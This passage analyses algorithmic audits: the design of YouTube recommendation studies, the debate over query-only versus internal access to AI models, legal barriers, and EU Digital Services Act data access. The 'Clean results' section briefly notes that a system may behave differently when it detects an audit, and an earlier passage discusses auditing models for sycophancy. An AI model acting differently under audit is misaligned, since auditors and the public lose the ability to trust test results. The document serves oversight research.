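If a far-right user's next 60 videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.12, the preference is 0.08, meaning the user chose videos further to the right than YouTube's top recommendations. In the experiment, this gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right news a user watched. For the heaviest far-right viewers, all three recommended paths were considerably more moderate than the user's own. A separate experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

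The researchers selected users carefully, classifying them only by their first 60 videos, so they could not favour people who went on to watch more extreme ones. Their regression is less convincing evidence than their comparison between groups. They cite its positive intercepts, between 0.016 and 0.047, as confirmation that recommendations moderate what people watch. But as they write the equation, the intercept is the predicted gap for someone who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first phase, and hardly anyone in this sample fits that description.

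In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's videos. Far-right recommendations beside the video disappeared after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

The word "preference" is a larger problem, because the real user also had recommendations and may have clicked on many of them. The control path therefore shows what a person watches with YouTube's recommender, not without it. Suppose the user in the example would have watched videos averaging 0.10 if YouTube had recommended nothing. The recommendations average 0.12, but the user clicks on the most partisan ones and ends up at 0.20. The recommender has then doubled the score, yet the formula still gives a preference of 0.08, which suggests that the recommender moderates what the user watches. The experiment supports the claim that following recommendations blindly leads to less partisan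 videos than these users actually watched, but not the broader conclusion that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences.

The study scored videos by channel, so the bots' scores would not change if YouTube picked the angriest videos from moderate channels. Averages can also hide extremes, because one far-left and one far-right video average out to the same score as two centrist ones. The control bots watched videos that users had chosen in 2021 and 2022, while the other bots received the recommendations of early 2023, so part of the gap may reflect a change in the news. The panel covered only desktop computers, and people may watch differently on their phones.

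### Different questions and different facts

The designs differ in what they hold fixed and in what they compare:

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it compares | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links without a history | The visitor's history, which is empty | Types of channel | What YouTube offers newcomers |
| Trained accounts | Clicking rule and amount of training | Accounts with different politics | Whether recommendations adapt to politics |
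| Browsing panel | Nothing | Types of viewer and routes to a video | How often people reach extreme videos, and how |
| Real users with set rules | Clicking rule | Liberals and conservatives, early and late steps | Where recommendations lead people who don't choose |
| Counterfactual bots | The first 60 videos | A user's own path and a recommended one | Whether blind following is more partisan than the user's path |

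Haroon et al. and Hosseinmardi et al. can both be right about whether YouTube feeds partisanship, even though their findings seem to conflict. Suppose recommendations average 0 for a centrist and 0.12 for a far-right user whose own path averages 0.20. The far-right user's recommendations are then more partisan than the centrist's but less partisan than the user's own path. The simulated users in Haroon et al. also received recommendations milder than their training videos, which is consistent with the results from the counterfactual bots.

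The two studies also seem to disagree about whether recommendations get worse along the trail. Haroon and colleagues found that the share of problematic channels doubled over ten steps, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no significant trend in the gap between the paths. But an average score is a poor way to detect a change that affects few videos. If the scores of 1.3 per cent of recommendations rose from 0 to 0.2, the average would rise by only 0.003.

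The reported lack of a trend is doubtful. The regression table gives the coefficient for "up next" as 0.000 but marks it as highly significant. Before rounding, the coefficient could be almost 0.0005 per video, which would add up to about 0.03 over 60 videos, as much as the intercept for that bot.

Studies have reached conflicting findings about which way, if any, YouTube's recommendations tilt politically. Ledwich and Zaitsev found an advantage for left-leaning and centrist channels. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, cite a 2023 audit by Ibrahim and colleagues that also found a leftward skew. But Haroon and colleagues found that centrist accounts received more right-leaning than centrist videos, and the volunteers in the Brookings study drifted slightly to the right whatever their own politics.

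Part of this dispute may come from where each scale puts its centre. Haroon and colleagues scored a video by looking at the people who had shared it on Twitter and counting the well-known left-wing (L) and right-wing (R) accounts they followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L).

Suppose the same number of people from each camp share a video, but those on the right each follow six such accounts and those on the left each follow four. The slant is then (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2, which the study counts as right-leaning. The researchers checked their scores against human judgements, so an error this large may be unlikely. A misplaced centre also cannot explain a drift over 20 steps, though the drift could arise if YouTube hosts more conservative than liberal political videos. Scoring the same recommendations with each team's method would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scales.

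### Results from 2026

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) again studied what YouTube recommends to users without a watch history. Between January and April 2022, before the French presidential election, their program opened YouTube's French news section more than 12,000 times, each time picking a video at random and letting autoplay choose four more. Politicians of the far left and far right were disproportionately visible, and YouTube's own creators did better than newspapers and radio stations.

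Ledwich and Zaitsev had found the opposite for established media, also without a watch history. The country, the year and the starting point all differed, so both results may be correct for their settings. Figeac and colleagues say they measured what the system shows first, not what it changes compared with an alternative. An auditor would also need to know how many videos each party had posted, and how popular they were, before blaming the ranking for the prominence of the extremes.

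Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, measured attitudes as well as viewing. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in 2021 and again in 2022 about their willingness to support illegal or violent action for their beliefs. Among those with enough viewing data, 52 had become markedly more extreme and 286 had hardly changed. The videos the 52 watched contained 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance than those the 286 watched.

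The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks. The researchers drew tens of thousands of videos at random from the two groups' histories and tested them as independent observations, although one group had only 52 people. Nearly every difference they tested was statistically significant. They also counted people as more extreme if their change was more than one standard deviation above the average. If changes follow a normal distribution, about 16 per cent of people would meet this threshold even if all the change were random error in their answers. In this study, 14.4 per cent met it. The study also recorded no recommendations, so it could not show whether YouTube had led anyone to the angrier videos.

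Earlier audits had left out the effect of browsing on other websites, where Google can track people. Chouaki and colleagues tested this by having simulated users read news articles elsewhere and then return to YouTube. In a preliminary test with 100 simulated users who visited articles containing misinformation, YouTube's recommendations became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The increase did not appear in a browser that blocks tracking. The measure compares the wording of videos and claims, so it may also count videos that debunk a claim.

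The counterfactual bots copied people's YouTube histories but not their other browsing. If the effect is real, a far-right user who also reads far-right websites may get more partisan recommendations than the bots did, and the experiment would make that person's recommendations look more moderate than they are. An auditor could check this by giving two bots the same YouTube history and having only one visit the news sites the user had read.

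## Limits set by access: what outsiders may see and what more access would add

Many doubts about the YouTube studies concern things the researchers could not see, such as what people read on other websites or how YouTube changed its software between two studies. An auditor with access to the company's records could settle some of these doubts. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs, and outsiders who ask for more have to deal with contracts, courts and regulators.

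### Whether queries are enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors who can only send queries miss too much. They compare this with white-box access, which opens up a model's parameters and internal calculations, and with "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They make three main objections to relying on queries:

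- The auditor cannot study the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model declines or because a separate filter blocks the answer, and the refusal looks the same from outside.
- Queries are a poor guide to causes. Methods that vary the input and watch the output often fail to identify what led to a decision, and language models' explanations of their own answers tend not to match how they arrived at them.
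- A list of failures gives the developer little help with repairs. Training the model on those failures may leave the underlying fault in place.

They also argue that white-box access can provide evidence that a fault is absent. In their example, which concerns sycophancy, if nobody can tell from a model's internal calculations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the model does not adapt to the user's politics than any number of sample answers. But if a prompt includes "As a conservative Republican", the model's internal calculations will almost certainly contain some trace of those words, whether or not they affect its answer. The auditor would probably find the trace and still have to test the model's behaviour.

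Cen and Alur judge each kind of access by what it can prove. Developers can end up with very different models from the same training data, procedure or design, so an auditor cannot determine from any one of these how the finished system behaves. Access to them can still provide useful warnings. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking software gave a "reaction", such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had seen the weights could have questioned them years before a whistleblower made them public in 2021.

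Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. Queries reveal few trade secrets, and an auditor can use the same test on different vendors' products, even before release. They acknowledge that queries cannot show what the developer intended or give a harmed person the reasons for a decision.

Harpenau and colleagues find that outsiders can carry out useful audits without the operator's help, but that its support can make the results more precise and easier to generalize. Suppose, for example, that an auditor finds 1,000 illegal posts on a platform. If the platform has already removed 9,000 others, it missed 10 per cent of the illegal posts, but if it has removed only 1,000, it missed half. The auditor needs the platform's removal records to tell which is the case.

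### Where the positions differ

Much of this dispute arises because the researchers have different audits in mind. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with rare but serious failures in general-purpose models, which random queries are unlikely to find. Cen and Alur are thinking of audits that test compliance with a defined criterion. New York's law on hiring tools, for example, requires auditors to compare selection rates, and they see no clear need for more than queries and a suitable set of applicants to do this.

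Both papers also define black-box access as the ability to submit any input to the model. Outsiders rarely have this on a live platform, where some inputs are hidden. Even if Cen and Alur are right that queries are enough for the women's association's purpose, the association may still be unable to send the queries it needs.

Researchers disagree about the risks of giving auditors more access. Cen and Alur warn that broad access could damage a company's competitive position or help attackers. Casper and colleagues think operators can control these risks by keeping a model's parameters on their own servers. Auditors could run their tests remotely or work on site under confidentiality agreements, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear facilities. But Casper and colleagues also say nobody has yet worked out how to make remote access both secure and flexible enough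 for a rigorous audit.

The two papers also differ on how far to trust the answers. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, and their own list of open problems includes audits that a company passes without meeting the criterion in spirit.

### Clean results

An operator or a system may behave differently when it detects an audit, so a result with no failures applies only to the conditions of the test. In the earlier example, 3,000 queries without a failure put an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on the failure rate, but this calculation assumes that the system treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's. Another 3,000 such queries without a failure would lower that limit but give no more reason to believe the assumption.

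A failure that the auditor finds is real, but it may be more or less common in ordinary use than in the test. If the auditor finds no failures, they can check that result against records of ordinary use, such as donated data or the operator's logs. If real users encounter failures that the test missed, the auditor should not report the system as compliant.

### Terms of service and false accounts

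Many platforms' terms of service forbid scraping (automated data collection), false accounts or both. A platform can close an auditor's accounts, as TikTok did, or sue for breach of contract. American researchers also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

Christian Sandvig and other researchers challenged this law in court in 2016. Some of them wanted to post invented profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, much like the women's association. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that merely breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the act. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had to fear prosecution. The ruling does not bind other courts or stop an operator from closing accounts or suing.

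An operator can obstruct an outside audit without going to court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a project that collected political advertisements from volunteers through a browser extension. Facebook said the extension broke its rules on scraping and endangered users' privacy, and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. An official at the commission replied that the settlement did not bar exceptions for public-interest research. The volunteers had agreed to share what they saw, but their consent did not oblige Facebook to allow the project.

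Harpenau and colleagues report that some courts have sided with auditors who broke a platform's terms, but that the legal position is still uncertain.

### Audit findings in court

Even a sound audit may be of little use as evidence. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of audit, using French law as an example.

A "Bobby" audit, named after the police officer on patrol, checks a precise rule. Suppose a travel site says it lists flights by price. For any two flights in positions i and j, the rule is

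if i < j, then price(i) ≤ price(j).

If a site must list cheaper flights first, one expensive flight listed above a cheaper one proves a violation. Such evidence is relatively easy to use in court, but a judge may reject it if the auditor had no right to use the input data. Testing a job site with real people's résumés from the web, for example, could breach data protection law. The method also requires a rule that a computer can check, such as a ban on showing advertisements to children under nine. A ban on showing them shocking videos would be too vague.

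In a "Sherlock" audit, the auditor uses many invented queries to build a model of the system and then studies the model. The auditor could find in this way that the travel site favours a business partner's flights, even if the site has never disclosed how it ranks them. Le Merrer and colleagues expect such findings to carry little weight in court, because they describe the auditor's model and only indirectly the real system. They think the findings are better suited to alerting the public. For either kind of audit, the auditor needs a right to audit, from the law or from the platform, and otherwise risks prosecution whatever the result.

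Matched profiles test a precise rule but use invented people, so they do not fit neatly into either category. Using invented people avoids the privacy problem but may break the site's ban on false accounts.

Le Merrer and colleagues write that if N queries reveal no violation, the observed probability of one is typically below 1/N. This is true of the sample but could mislead a court, because for the system itself the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 3/N on the violation rate.

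### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

Some platforms used to give researchers data voluntarily. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later, as Boutopoulou recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has since given researchers a legal claim to data from the largest platforms and search engines. It distinguishes two kinds of data:

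| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Public posts and view counts | Records of flagged posts, results of the platform's own experiments |
| Who may apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the country where the platform is established |

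In both cases, the research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's health. The European Commission (2025) also requires applicants for public data to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and request only the data they need.

Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since 29 October 2025, according to the law firm RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). If the regulator approves an application, it requests the data from the platform, which can ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets. Researchers may not know which data exist, so platforms have to publish catalogues. The catalogues are still superficial, according to a September 2026 lecture by the social scientist Katrin Weller, summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital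 Services Act* (2026).

Article 40 applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million users a month in the EU, so it does not help with a small job site, a court's risk score or an employer's screening tool. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, as Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026). Auditors of chatbots have lacked records of real conversations, and researchers may now be able to request them, at least for ChatGPT's search functions.

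### How requests have fared

The first researchers to apply found the procedure harder than they had expected. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their request for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They filed it with the Dutch regulator on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, refused the request on 19 February 2026 because it failed on five of seven points.

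Among other things, the team had not justified the data and time periods it wanted or shown that it could keep the data secure. It also failed to prove that its members worked at universities, because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data protection staff from the start.

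The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026. In mid-September, Weller said that they had not approved any. The law had therefore not yet given auditors any non-public data, but the first applications were less than a year old, so this does not show that it has failed.

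X rejected about three quarters of requests for its public data and TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Bruns's conference notes on Snurblog. The applications may have differed in quality, so these figures alone do not prove that X was stricter.

The Commission had other evidence against X, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million in its first decision of this kind under the act. The fine was for X's misleading blue check marks, inadequate advertisement archive and obstacles to research. Those obstacles included terms that forbade even eligible researchers to scrape public data, so such a ban can itself break EU law. In July 2026 the Commission approved X's plan to comply, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

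### What more access can correct

More access helps most when auditors cannot see a system's inputs or do not know who its users are. An auditor with YouTube's logs could see which recommendations people received and what data the system had about them. OpenSCHUFA would not have depended on people who chose to donate their files if it had had a list of all SCHUFA scores.

Operators can protect users' privacy while giving this access, but doing so makes auditing harder. Harpenau and colleagues describe a proposal in which a platform runs its ad delivery software on groups of users and gives the auditor only the distribution of scores, with random noise added. With typical settings, the auditor needs a sample about four times as large. They also cite evidence that synthetic records of individuals, another way to protect privacy, can give unreliable results.

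More access does not correct a poor measure or ensure the right comparison. An auditor who knew all of the COMPAS code would still have to judge its forecasts by arrests instead of crimes. The researchers who worked with Meta in 2020 could change the feed itself, but their results still depended on how Meta was ranking posts in those weeks.

New York's hiring law shows how a measure can fail even when the employer hands over all its records. Cen and Alur point out that auditors may not infer an applicant's sex or race, so they have to leave out anyone who did not state it. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, and 100 of each do not state their sex. The tool guesses it from their first names:

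| | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Stated their sex | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |
| Did not state it | 10 of 100 (10%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| All | 130 of 500 (26%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |

The official audit would report equal selection rates and miss the gap of four points.

Access to confidential data can also make mistakes harder to find. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to prevent researchers from sharing Article 40 data outside their team. A mistake like the one Barenstein found in ProPublica's published file might then go unnoticed.
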